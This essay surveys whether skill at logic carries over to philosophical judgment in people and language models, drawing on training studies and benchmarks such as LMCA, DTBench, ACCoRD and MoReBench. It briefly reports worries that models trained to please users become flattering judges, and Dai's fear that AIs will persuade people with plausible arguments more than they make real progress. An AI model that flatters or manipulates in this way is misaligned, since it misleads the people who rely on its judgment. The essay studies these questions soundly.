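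Lehman and colleagues describe a 1986 study in which Patricia Cheng, Richard Nisbett and others tried to teach people to reason better. Neither an intensive session on conditional rules nor a university course in logic improved people's performance. People did improve after brief training in how obligations work, which had them think about what someone must do once a certain condition holds. This training helped most with problems that people could understand as obligations.

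Abstract training can still transfer. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) found that people reasoned better about many subjects after training in abstract statistical rules. Lehman and colleagues compared first-year and third-year graduate students, and found that training in law, medicine and psychology, none of which is a degree in formal logic, improved reasoning with conditionals. Training in chemistry didn't. Their explanation is that everyday life and some professions use rules about permission, cause and probability, whereas the rules of formal logic are further from how people normally think.

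The finding about logic courses may partly reflect the task, which other psychologists have criticized as a measure of reasoning. Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016), in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?*, used a more sophisticated test of reasoning with abstract conditionals. Students who already had some experience of logic improved during a formal logic course, but beginners didn't. Logic may take a lot of practice to learn, or the students who had chosen it before may have been more interested in it. Either way, the test measured conditional reasoning, which is close to what the course taught.

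Studying other subjects can affect conditional reasoning too. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, followed students studying either mathematics or English beyond the compulsory school age. Without being taught logic, the mathematics students changed how they reasoned with "if", but not towards its textbook meaning.

The most encouraging result is that undergraduates' grades improved after an introductory logic course, especially among students who had started with low marks. Quintana and Schunn's *Who Benefits From a Foundational Logic Course?* (2019) found this in the records of almost 15,000 students in health, science and engineering. Comparing changes in grades over time can account for better students choosing logic, but it can't rule out that some students took the course just as they were becoming more serious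 about their studies. Grades also depend on much besides reasoning.

### Reflection tests and philosophical views

Philosophers have sometimes suggested that careful thinkers tend towards certain philosophical views. Psychologists measure one kind of careful thinking with reflection tests, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

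In two studies, Byrd (2022), *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, gave reflection tests and questions about philosophy to 1,299 people, many of them philosophers. The second and better study, with 705 people, used 14 newer reflection questions, nine of them about logic. For example, if all flowers have petals and roses have petals, does it follow that roses are flowers? (It doesn't.) Participants also gave their views on 19 philosophical issues.

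Reflection scores were clearly correlated with views on eight of the 19. Byrd then controlled for other differences between people, including philosophical training, personality, mathematical ability, age and gender. Only three of the eight links remained:

- People who gave more of the tempting answers were more likely to believe in God.
- People who gave more correct answers were more likely to think that science describes the fundamental nature of the world.
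- Reflection scores still predicted views about whether names like "Santa Claus" have to refer to something that exists.

The links with views about the mind, mental content, politics, personal identity and the runaway tram disappeared, but some may be real and just hard to detect. Nearly everyone who avoided a tempting answer gave the correct one, so the two scores contain almost the same information. Byrd put both into the same analysis, which makes their separate effects hard to distinguish.

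The second study also included seven syllogisms without tempting answers, as a plainer measure of logical competence. Scores on these syllogisms predicted views about names, politics and personal identity, but not about God, science or the tram. So being good at syllogisms and resisting tempting answers are associated with different philosophical views.

Even a strong link would show only which views careful or logical people hold, not whether they hold them for good reasons. An atheist may see the link with belief in God as a sign that reflection helps, but a theist would look for another explanation. These links are also correlations, so they don't show that practice at logic would change anyone's mind.

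### From students and small models to large ones

A student in a logic course does perhaps a few hundred exercises and hears explanations of why the rules work. The model copies that Yang and colleagues trained went through 5,000 problems 15 times and received rewards but no explanations. We can't tell from studies of students whether more practice would produce transfer that a course can't or a narrower skill.

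Correlations between people's abilities are an even less reliable guide to models. People who are good at logic have often had a long education and are good at many other things, so a person's high logic score is also evidence of other abilities. But a language model can go from 21% to 97.7% on knights-and-knaves puzzles in a single round of training and stay bad at most other puzzles.

The experiments on models used only those with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. Yin and colleagues got the same pattern at 4 and 8 billion parameters, but that is a small range for predicting how the best systems would behave. A larger model might show more transfer, because it has more knowledge for training to bring out. It might also show less, because some of the gains in small models probably come from learning to follow instructions and present answers, which a larger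 model can already do.

Developers also train their main models on many subjects, whereas most of these experiments used one at a time. In a separate evaluation, Yang and colleagues found that a copy trained only on knights and knaves puzzles scored 88.1% on them, while one trained on science before the puzzles scored 80.5% and one trained on a mix of mathematics, science and logic scored 95.4%. A large model that learns logic alongside many other subjects might connect them in ways that these small models didn't.

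A direct test would give one copy of a large model extra practice at logic and another copy the same amount of practice at something else, then ask experts to compare their philosophical arguments without knowing which copy wrote which. None of these experiments did that. Comparing philosophical arguments from models with and without extended reasoning comes closer, but such models can differ in much more than their amount of logic practice.

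## How models do at judging philosophical arguments

Open philosophical questions have no answer key, but experts can judge how much a particular objection damages a particular position, and researchers can check whether a model agrees with them. Cooper and colleagues built the LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset for this purpose.

### How experts rate an objection

Each LMCA item contains a text that defends a position and a critique of that text. The topics include ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Many of the texts come from books, blogs and philosophy coursework, and language models wrote others. An expert reads the text and the critique, then gives the critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

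- **Centrality:** how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** what proportion of the critique is true.
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the critique is padding.
- **Single issue:** whether the critique sticks to one point.
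- **Overall:** how good the critique is, all things considered.

The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose a text gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, each 50% likely to hold, so the conclusion is 75% likely. Without one of the reasons, the conclusion is 50% likely, which is a third lower. A critique of that reason therefore has a centrality of about 0.33. If it half refutes the reason, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17. The expert then adjusts this number for insight, clarity and mistakes.

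Under the rubric, raters should also give no weight to "Most philosophers reject dualism" as an objection to an argument for dualism, because it gives no reason to think dualism false. They should usually give a strength of zero to a critique whose only objection is that the position "does not justify its claims".

Raters can score a critique's centrality and strength differently and still agree about the critique overall. One text recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it frees them from voting strategically. The critique shows that voters would still have to think strategically. One expert gave it 0.5 for centrality and 0.55 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.28 and 0.32, and the experts' overall scores were 0.27 and 0.35. Cooper and colleagues use the product, not the two separate scores, when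 they compare models with experts.

To find out how much experts agree, four to six people rated up to 52 critiques independently and then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. Most of the initial disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently. For one critique, raters largely agreed about its strength even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was right. This supports the idea that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions.

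One of the remaining disagreements was about an intuition used against the text's claim that only active interference by others, not poverty, can make people less free. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and says it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. The experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the comparison.

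### The Aunt Dahlia argument

Many philosophers accept that there is a gap between "is" and "ought", meaning that no moral conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. One LMCA text claims to bridge the gap with this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

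According to the text, both premises are descriptive, since one states what someone believes and the other states that her beliefs are true. The argument is clearly valid.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because the word appears only inside a report of what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Someone who believes there are no moral obligations can accept that report, just as someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can accept that Tom does. Three experts scored this critique near zero, while Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2025, rated it excellent.

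| | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

A better critique is that the second premise implies a moral claim. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. Anyone who denies that there are obligations has to reject this if Aunt Dahlia believes in any. The experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1 overall.

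Everyone, including Opus 4, agreed that the argument is valid, so recognizing validity didn't help tell the good critique from the bad one. But Opus 4's mistake was partly logical. It could have checked whether the first premise alone implies any obligation, and a simple countermodel shows that it doesn't. Opus 4 even noted that the premise only describes a belief, but then said it smuggles in moral content. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Showing models worked examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

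### Models with and without extended reasoning

In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared about 40 models using pairs of critiques of the same text. If a model ranks a pair in the wrong order, its error is the difference between the expert's two ratings. If it ranks the two critiques equally, its error is half that difference. Preferring the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument to the good one gives an error of 1, while reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. Random ratings gave an average error of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080.

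For ten pairs of models, the researchers could compare a version that used extended reasoning with one that didn't.

| Model | Error without extended reasoning | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
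| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Mistral Medium / Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Small / Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Extended reasoning was associated with lower error in six pairs, higher error in three and the same error in one. Every difference is smaller than the margin of error on the scores. By contrast, reasoning models usually score much higher than non-reasoning models on tests of mathematics or grid puzzles.

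Cooper and colleagues were somewhat surprised, because they think longer reasoning can help people and models rate critiques. Their best guess is that developers train extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that this training doesn't generalize to philosophical questions. They didn't test this guess, and the result could have other causes. Even without extended reasoning, the models wrote out some analysis before giving their scores, as Opus 4 did in the Aunt Dahlia case, so the table shows only the effect of additional reasoning. The margins of error were around 0.02, so the comparison could also have missed a modest benefit.

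These scores can be roughly compared with results on ZebraLogic, a test made of logic grid puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved more than twice as many of the puzzles as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, but it had a higher error at rating critiques (0.122 against 0.103). The margins of error overlap, so o1 may not be the worse judge, but it clearly didn't have the large lead at rating critiques that it had in logic puzzles.

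However, models that are stronger overall did rank higher. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 did much better than Claude 3 Opus (0.099 against 0.148), and a company's larger models usually did better than its smaller ones. Cooper and colleagues had worried that newer models might be worse judges because companies train them to please users, or because safety training makes them less likely to question widely accepted ideas. Since newer models also tend to be better at logic, models with higher logic scores generally give better ratings. But the comparison of models with and without extended reasoning suggests that much of this correlation may come from something else the stronger models share, such as broader knowledge.

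Even GPT-5 agreed with Cooper less closely than a fellow expert, Oesterheld, did. On a second measure, which combines most of the seven scores, GPT-5's ratings differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.208 on the critiques that both experts rated, compared with 0.139 for Oesterheld's.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests into one score. LMCA, which has grown since 2025 and now has 560 texts and 1,461 critiques, makes up 60% of the score. DTBench, on decision theory, and ACCoRD, on whether a model's opinions are consistent, make up 20% each.

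The LMCA score is now 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. A model that rated every critique 0.2 too high would lose no points, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the correlation.

Even a perfect judge wouldn't score 100, because the experts' ratings contain some random error. From how closely the experts agree, Cooper and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 85. If each rating is the critique's true quality plus random error, a correlation of 0.85 means that about 72% (0.85²) of the variation in the ratings reflects quality and the rest is noise. The other two tests have ceilings of about 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is:

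0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely predict that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. They note that Claude Fable 5 isn't Anthropic's best model on this index, though it beats the company's other models on many outside tests.

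However, Fable 5 got 98% of DTBench's questions right. These questions involve situations where someone can predict what an agent will do, or where the agent interacts with copies of itself. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both.

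Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the option that would be the best news about the outcome. If you take only the opaque box, you can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If you take both, you can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so you should take only the opaque box. Under causal decision theory, you should consider only what your choice can cause. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way, so you should take both.

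What each decision theory recommends has a definite answer, but which theory is right is an open question. According to Epoch AI, DTBench scores models on 407 questions with objectively correct answers. It also includes 130 unscored questions about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

Fable 5 scored 98% on DTBench, while the best models scored much lower on LMCA. We would expect this gap if models are better at working out what follows from a theory than at judging how much an objection matters. But the tests also differ in other ways. DTBench is multiple-choice, and guessing gets 40%. Some of LMCA's model-written critiques were included because the best AI judges disagreed about them, which makes the test harder for models in particular.

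Flaws in the ratings may also explain part of the gap. Random error can't explain all of it, because the ceiling of 85 already allows for such error, but that ceiling depends on only a few raters. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and more than half of the critiques have only one rating. Several raters also work together, so they may share opinions about what makes a good objection. If they share a mistake, a model that avoids it will lose points, as a perfect reasoner would on a logic test with wrong labels.

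### Training a model on the experts' ratings

A model that does badly on LMCA may lack philosophical ability, or it may have the ability but not be using it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an experiment on this with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. The researchers trained the model on a few hundred of the experts' ratings. The model had to rate each critique with a single digit, without writing any reasoning first.

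On critiques the model hadn't seen, training closed about half of the gap between it and Claude Opus 4.8. Training for four times as long helped more. In one trial, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after the normal run and to 0.053 after the longer one.

Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. Before training, the model gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the worthless critiques written by language models and 10% of those written by people. After training, it scored none of them that high. The untrained model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for a good argument. But the dataset's creators chose the model-written critiques partly because they were hard for AI judges, which could also explain why more of them got high scores.

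The trained model could have learned to distrust a certain style rather than to judge arguments. To check, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the improvement remained. They conclude that models can judge philosophical arguments better than they normally do, and that a small amount of expert data can bring out this ability. However, the trained model may also have learned the preferences of the expert who provided the ratings.

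In the same experiment, Opus 4.8's error was 0.050 when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.065 when it answered immediately. For the untrained Qwen model, the figures were 0.100 and 0.108. So some reasoning seems to help, at least for a strong model. This newer finding doesn't contradict the 2025 results, which compared extended reasoning with shorter written analysis rather than with no reasoning.

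### Whether a model's opinions fit together

Researchers can also test a model's opinions on open questions without expert ratings. If a model gives a 60% chance that fish feel pain, it can't consistently give a 70% chance that both fish feel pain and fishing for sport is wrong. In ACCoRD, the third test in the index, separate copies of the same model answer related questions like these, and the test checks whether their answers are consistent. Models wrote the nearly 14,000 checks, but only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues approved count towards the index.

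Deduction should help more with consistency than with any other part of philosophical judgment, yet even the best models scored well below the maximum for consistency in August 2026. They probably know that two claims together can't be more likely than one of them alone. But each copy of a model sees only its own question, so the model has to form opinions stable enough that its answers agree even though the copies can't compare them.

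A perfect consistency score wouldn't show that the opinions were sensible. A model that answered 50% to both questions about fish would pass without evaluating either one. Inconsistency is more informative, because it shows that at least one of the answers is wrong.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a similar kind of consistency on questions with known answers. For example, a model might read a news source's track record and then say how likely one of its reports is to be true. In separate conversations, it also says how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the report is to be true if the source is careful or careless. Suppose it says that the source is 70% likely to be careful, and that the report is 90% likely to be true if so and 50% likely if not. These answers imply that the report is 78% likely to be true:

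0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

If the model said 70% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. Potash measured such gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so that the difference between 1% and 2% counts about as much as the difference between 33% and 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
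| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

The two most consistent models reasoned the least. The models ran at different effort settings, so this comparison alone proves little. But when Potash asked the same model the same question in different words, the answers with more reasoning weren't more consistent either.

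The gaps almost disappeared on the simpler questions, which stated every probability and only required a calculation. They were largest when the records used words like "usually" and the claim had several connected parts. On those questions, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Philosophical arguments also rarely come with numbers, so a model's consistency in calculations is little evidence that it will judge those arguments consistently.

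Some inconsistency comes from answers that shift with a question's wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but when Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gap mostly changed direction, while much more of Gemini's stayed the same. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's gap. Within every model, larger gaps tended to go with less accurate answers, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign where no one knows the right answer, though Potash's questions weren't philosophical.

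### Moral dilemmas

Another approach is to list what a good answer should contain. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. One dilemma is whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

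The criteria don't favour one conclusion. When experts wrote careful answers on opposite sides of 30 dilemmas, the two sets had almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Even good answers of about 500 words therefore fall well short of meeting every criterion.

Chiu and colleagues used the criteria to mark the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about "logical process". (The paper's text gives 41.5%, but its figures average 47.9%.) Chiu and colleagues use "logical process" to mean explaining how different moral considerations bear on each other, which is closer to weighing reasons than to deduction.

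The models' scores correlated only weakly (−0.245 to 0.216) with their scores on four other tests, which covered competition mathematics, programming, difficult academic questions and user preferences. Chiu and colleagues conclude that such tests can't predict moral reasoning. However, with only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.36 to 0.67. The models were also all fairly strong, and a narrow range of ability weakens correlations. None of the four tests measured formal logic.

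Another problem is that the researchers marked the models' reasoning, but companies like Google and OpenAI usually show only a summary of it, so a low score may reflect a brief summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro met only 27% of the "logical process" criteria, the lowest share of any model, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that its skill at mathematics and code doesn't easily transfer to ethics. But Gemini 2.5 Pro came first out of 13 models when Zhu and Lazar marked the models' answers instead of their reasoning in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026).

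Zhu and Lazar think *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. An answer to a dilemma doesn't normally mention every relevant consideration, so they asked models to write a list of criteria, as the experts had done. Lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the experts' points. The same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' criteria are too specific. The instructions said that each criterion should cover one thing that most good answers would include, but some require several things at once or a particular way of making a point. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that broke this rule, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking its work. This changed 44% of the criteria and raised the models' average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

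Zhu and Lazar's results make it hard to read the original scores as evidence that models are bad at ethics, but they are weaker evidence that models are good at it. The models they scored included the two that had revised the criteria, and more general criteria are easier to meet. On the revised criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The lists from Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, covered 81% of the experts' points. A test on which such different models score about the same probably measures whether they can name relevant considerations, not how well they weigh them. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that this kind of test can't establish whether an answer's recommendation follows from the considerations it lists.

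### Reconstructing moral arguments

In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at how premises support a moral conclusion. They took arguments from Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on ethics and asked models to supply either the conclusion given the premises or the premises given the conclusion.

One argument concerns an imaginary machine that would give you a life of perfect pleasure cut off from reality. If only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine. But refusing isn't irrational, because friendship, knowledge and achievement are valuable in themselves. The conclusion is that pleasure isn't the only thing with value in itself.

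Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1, which looks poor. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are right) with recall (the share of the right claims that the model gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that lists four conclusions, one of them right, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, so its score is only 0.4. Many models lost points this way because the prompt asked them to list every conclusion that the premises support. Others split a conclusion like "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves and got no credit for either.

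When Kierans and colleagues retested five models with clearer instructions, such as how many premises to give, each model's best score was between 0.65 and 0.68. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best instructions for each model after testing. With the same instructions for every model, the average was 0.58.

Even the higher scores are hard to interpret. The AI judge's grades matched a person's only moderately well, and no human experts took the test for comparison. Removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered the models' scores and sometimes raised them, which suggests that the models had already learned these famous arguments and could recall the standard conclusions without working them out from the premises.

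### Research proposals and philosophical essays

Practical decisions can also depend on judgments that no one can easily check. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred, with guessing expected to score 50%.

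The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%. Claude Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index the same month, scored near chance, as did GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions.

Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77%, but when researchers first rated the proposals on their own, their preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. Discussing the proposals in pairs and keeping only strong preferences raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different ratings raised it to 77%. The test therefore leaves out the closest decisions, on which experts disagree.

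A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and pointed out that Fable 5 used very little reasoning. On that view, neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

In all these tests, models judge arguments, list considerations or fill in missing steps. Philosophers also have to come up with their own arguments and develop them at length. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are running the AI Philosophy Competition to see how well AI can do this. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit up to three original essays, written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced each one. The judges are philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

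A good winning essay would be evidence that AI can produce good philosophy with some human guidance. But as with a published proof, one success wouldn't show how often the system fails, or whether it could have picked out the good essay on its own.

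## Arguments that deductive skill carries over to philosophy

Direct tests of philosophical judgment are still few and hard to interpret, so people who expect AI to become good at philosophy rely mainly on more general arguments. Two of the arguments below start from skill at deduction and two from skill at reasoning more broadly.

### Fewer deductive mistakes

The most modest argument treats deduction as one component of philosophy:

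1. Philosophical reasoning includes deductive steps, and a mistake in one of them can lead to a wrong conclusion.
2. A model that is better at deduction makes fewer of these mistakes.
3. So, other things being equal, a model that is better at deduction is better at philosophy.

Both premises are hard to deny, but the improvement may be small. Suppose a model evaluates an argument correctly only if it correctly interprets the argument, checks its validity and judges its premises, and that it succeeds at these steps 80%, 95% and 60% of the time, independently. It then gets the whole evaluation right 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 45.6% of the time. Perfect deduction would raise this only to 48%, whereas judging the premises correctly 70% of the time would raise it to 53.2%.

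If the same model had checked validity correctly only half the time, making its deduction perfect would have doubled its success rate, from 24% to 48%. So the component argument mattered more for 2023 models than it does for today's best models.

These percentages are invented, but there is some evidence that deduction is no longer the weakest part. Claude Fable 5 almost always works out what a decision theory recommends, while even the best models are clearly worse at rating objections. Models still make some deductive mistakes, such as Claude Opus 4's misjudgment of the Aunt Dahlia argument, and basic slips in long proofs. But the deductive part of a typical philosophical argument is only a few steps long.

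The computer engineer Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, describes a part of philosophy that this calculation leaves out. He thinks of a debate as an exponentially growing tree of arguments, counterarguments and further replies. If every argument gets three replies, the fifth round contains 243 replies and the tenth contains 59,049. No one can explore the whole tree, so people use their judgment to decide which branches to follow. Fast, reliable deduction would let a model discard the invalid arguments, but a huge number of valid ones would remain.

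Dai fears that AIs will become better at producing plausible arguments and persuading people than at making real progress in philosophy. Anyone can construct a valid argument for any conclusion by choosing suitable premises. If readers take careful logic as a sign that the premises are also good, a skilled logician with bad judgment could mislead them more than a sloppy one.

### General ability as a common cause

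Logic scores might be informative about philosophy even if deduction contributed nothing to it:

1. General ability largely determines both how well a model does on logic tests and how well it judges philosophical questions.
2. A near-ceiling logic score is evidence of high general ability.
3. So a near-ceiling logic score is evidence of good philosophical judgment.

Among schoolchildren, shoe size is evidence of reading ability because both increase with age, even though bigger shoes don't make anyone a better reader. If parents bought their children shoes of random sizes, shoe size would stop being evidence of age. Training a model specifically on logic puzzles could weaken the second premise in the same way.

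Suppose half of all models have high general ability and that, without special training, 90% of those models score near the ceiling on a logic test, compared with 10% of the others. A model that scores near the ceiling then has a 90% chance of having high general ability. Now suppose that developers train all the models on similar puzzles, so that 98% of the high-ability models and 80% of the others score near the ceiling. The chance that a near-ceiling model has high general ability falls to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.80), or about 55%, which is barely more than the 50% we would have assumed without seeing the score.

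Something like this happened to the small model that reached 97.7% on knights-and-knaves puzzles but remained poor at most other puzzles. The common-cause argument is therefore strongest for scores on tests unlike anything the developer trained for.

Another remedy is to combine many tests, since a developer can't easily train narrowly for all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a single underlying trait from a model's scores on many benchmarks, much as psychologists estimate IQ. But Lewis argues in *General capability* that this trait is only a tendency to score well on benchmarks, and so a distorted measure of general capability. One reason is that the models partly shape which benchmarks exist. If researchers mostly write tests that programs can mark, a model could have a high index but poor judgment about questions that programs can't mark.

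The philosopher Timothy Williamson offers some support for the first premise. He thinks philosophy is a science that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) argues that if philosophers use much the same methods as other scientists, and make progress through many small contributions, then AIs that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too.

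That post also quotes a 2023 reply in which Dai argued that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that their methods don't look very similar. He concluded that it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. The post tentatively agrees with Dai. A commenter adds that logic and set theory give us a formal account of mathematics, and that science has at least an imperfect one, but philosophy has nothing comparable.

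Williamson's view is also consistent with AI being much better at some sciences than others. AI's most impressive results so far are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a program can check a proof. Even if philosophy is an ordinary science, it may be one where such checks are rare.

### Philosophical knowledge as a by-product

Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who writes about philosophy under that name, makes a different argument in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. It runs roughly as follows:

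1. Evolution did not select people for having true philosophical beliefs.
2. People have some philosophical knowledge anyway, because evolution gave them a general ability to reason.
3. Superintelligent AI may also need a general ability to reason.
4. So superintelligent AI may acquire philosophical knowledge by default, without anyone training it for philosophy.

The first premise is plausible, since answering Newcomb's problem correctly didn't help our ancestors have more children. Bentham's Bulldog supports the second by listing things that people seem to know, such as that the external world is real and that average utilitarianism is false.

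Average utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. A standard objection starts from a world where everyone is in agony. Adding a million people in slightly less agony would raise the average, so the theory implies that this would improve the world. Most philosophers find this absurd. We can derive the implication by deduction, but we need intuition to recognize that it is absurd.

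Bentham's Bulldog gives two replies to the suggestion that people know moral truths only because those truths depend on human attitudes. First, this can't explain all philosophical knowledge, since whether God exists doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Second, if moral truths are about what people would value under ideal conditions, an AI should find them easier to discover, because what people would value can be checked.

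AIs might also lack something that people use in philosophy. For example, an AI that can't feel pain might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that AIs will probably pick up many human intuitions from human writing, and notes that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. If consciousness proved necessary, developers could try to build conscious AIs to do philosophy.

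The essay raises a more serious worry, that reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent without correcting wrong starting points. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild headache on a Wednesday. His preferences needn't be contradictory, so better deduction wouldn't change them.

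Bentham's Bulldog replies that people know things that coherence alone cannot establish. For example, they know that the universe is billions of years old, even though it is consistent to suppose that it began five minutes ago with fossils and memories in place. The intuitions that make an AI superintelligent about checkable questions might also make it good at uncheckable ones.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument less relevant to logic scores. A perfect deductive reasoner couldn't rule out that the universe began five minutes ago, so people must reject that hypothesis by some means other than deduction. The general ability in the second and third premises must therefore include something like a sense of which starting assumptions are plausible, and logic tests don't measure that.

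Dai observes that people who have read the same philosophical literature can reach very different conclusions. One explanation is that their conclusions rest only on the intuitions they started with. If so, two flawless reasoners with different intuitions could disagree forever, even about questions that seem to have objective answers. A commenter on the post *How to not do decision theory backwards* makes a related objection to reflective equilibrium, which is that because people's intuitions differ, the method seems to imply that there is no fact about which decision theory is right. The commenter thinks this could be true but probably isn't, and objects to a method that assumes it.

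Disagreement also makes the second premise harder to assess. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first time. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. Bentham's Bulldog says one third, but other people who have studied the problem say one half. At least one side has used a general ability to reason and reached the wrong answer. If we count as knowledge only what nearly everyone accepts, such as the reality of the external world, the argument supports much less optimism about open questions.

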